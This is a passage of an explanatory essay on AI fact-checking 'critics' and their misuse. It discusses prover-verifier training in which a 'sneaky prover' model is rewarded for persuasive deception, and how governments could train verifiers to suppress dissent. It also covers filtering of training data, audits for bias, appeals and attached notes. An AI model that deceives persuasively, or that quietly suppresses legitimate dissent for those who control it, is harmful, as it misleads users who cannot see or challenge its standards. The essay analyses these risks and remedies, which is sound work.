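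China's regulator also has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give "safe" answers. A government could easily use a set like this as ground truth in a prover-verifier game. The training would work as designed, and the verifier would learn to reject arguments against official positions. The sneaky prover would earn its reward by writing convincing dissent, and the verifier would then be trained to detect it.

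Developers in democracies also filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed sites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. Their technique is much the same as the Chinese one, but they explained publicly what they had removed and why, so other people can object.

Ball and Hackemann accept that the line is sometimes unclear, because societies disagree about the limits of free speech. They regard control of a model as clear misuse when it violates recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. By the second test, a critic with secret standards could be a problem in a democracy too.

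One reply is that a government bent on censorship doesn't need these methods, since it can ban foreign models, as China has done. Another is that courts and constitutions protect people in liberal democracies, but Ball and Hackemann answer that this protection depends on governments being willing and able to enforce it. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop the government from requiring censorship, but it might also protect a company that manipulated its own model. Fear of disinformation can weaken these protections because it can increase support for repressive policies, as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out.

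### Keeping a critic from becoming a censor

Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards would do serious harm. They recommend more transparency, public education, better tests for censorship and political bias, and competition among models.

Competition would let a reader who distrusts one critic consult another. But this works only where the government allows a choice, and people may choose the critic that agrees with them. Competing critics can also share a blind spot. In the Stanford test, nine of the ten sites that chatbots cited most often were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services were not.

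Open methods, which Forethought also recommends, would let outsiders look for bias. When NewsGuard withheld its full list of questions, other researchers could not work out exactly why their results were so different. Auditors can also test a critic without seeing inside it, by submitting pairs of claims with equally good evidence, one embarrassing to the government and one to the opposition, and comparing the verdicts.

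A right of appeal would help people whom a critic wrongly accused. An appeal requires a written objection and a decision by someone independent of the operator. But propagandists could appeal too, and a flood of bad appeals would delay the good ones.

Attaching notes instead of removing posts limits the damage from every kind of mistake. People can still read a post that an automated critic has wrongly flagged and judge the objection for themselves, but false posts stay up too. A government could still order notes on its opponents' posts, but readers would see what the opponents had written. This protection disappears if a platform quietly shows posts with notes to far fewer people.

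### Conditions that favour each side

The balance depends on the claim and on who is checking it.

| Factor | Favours the deceiver | Favours the critic | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice | Propagandists can test as many drafts as they like | A draft can pass only if its facts are right | *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* |
| Models | A very small critic faces a strong deceiver | The critic has trained against many strong attackers | Kirchner and colleagues |
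| Evidence | Only the propagandist has covered the subject | Reliable reports exist and the critic can find them | GDI; Stanford HAI |
| Timing | The falsehood does its damage within hours | The claim circulates for months or years | NewsGuard; Laprevotte |
| Readers | They never see the objection, or they distrust its source | They ask for a check, or see a note they trust | Renault and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
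| Control | A government that spreads disinformation also runs the critic | Several independent critics publish their standards and hear appeals | Ball and Hackemann |

Training a deceiver and a critic together directly affects only their models and how much practice they get. It might also teach the critic to distrust a source it already has reason to doubt. The other factors, such as access to evidence and readers, depend much more on journalists, platforms and governments, so both sides may gain more from better access than from another round of training.
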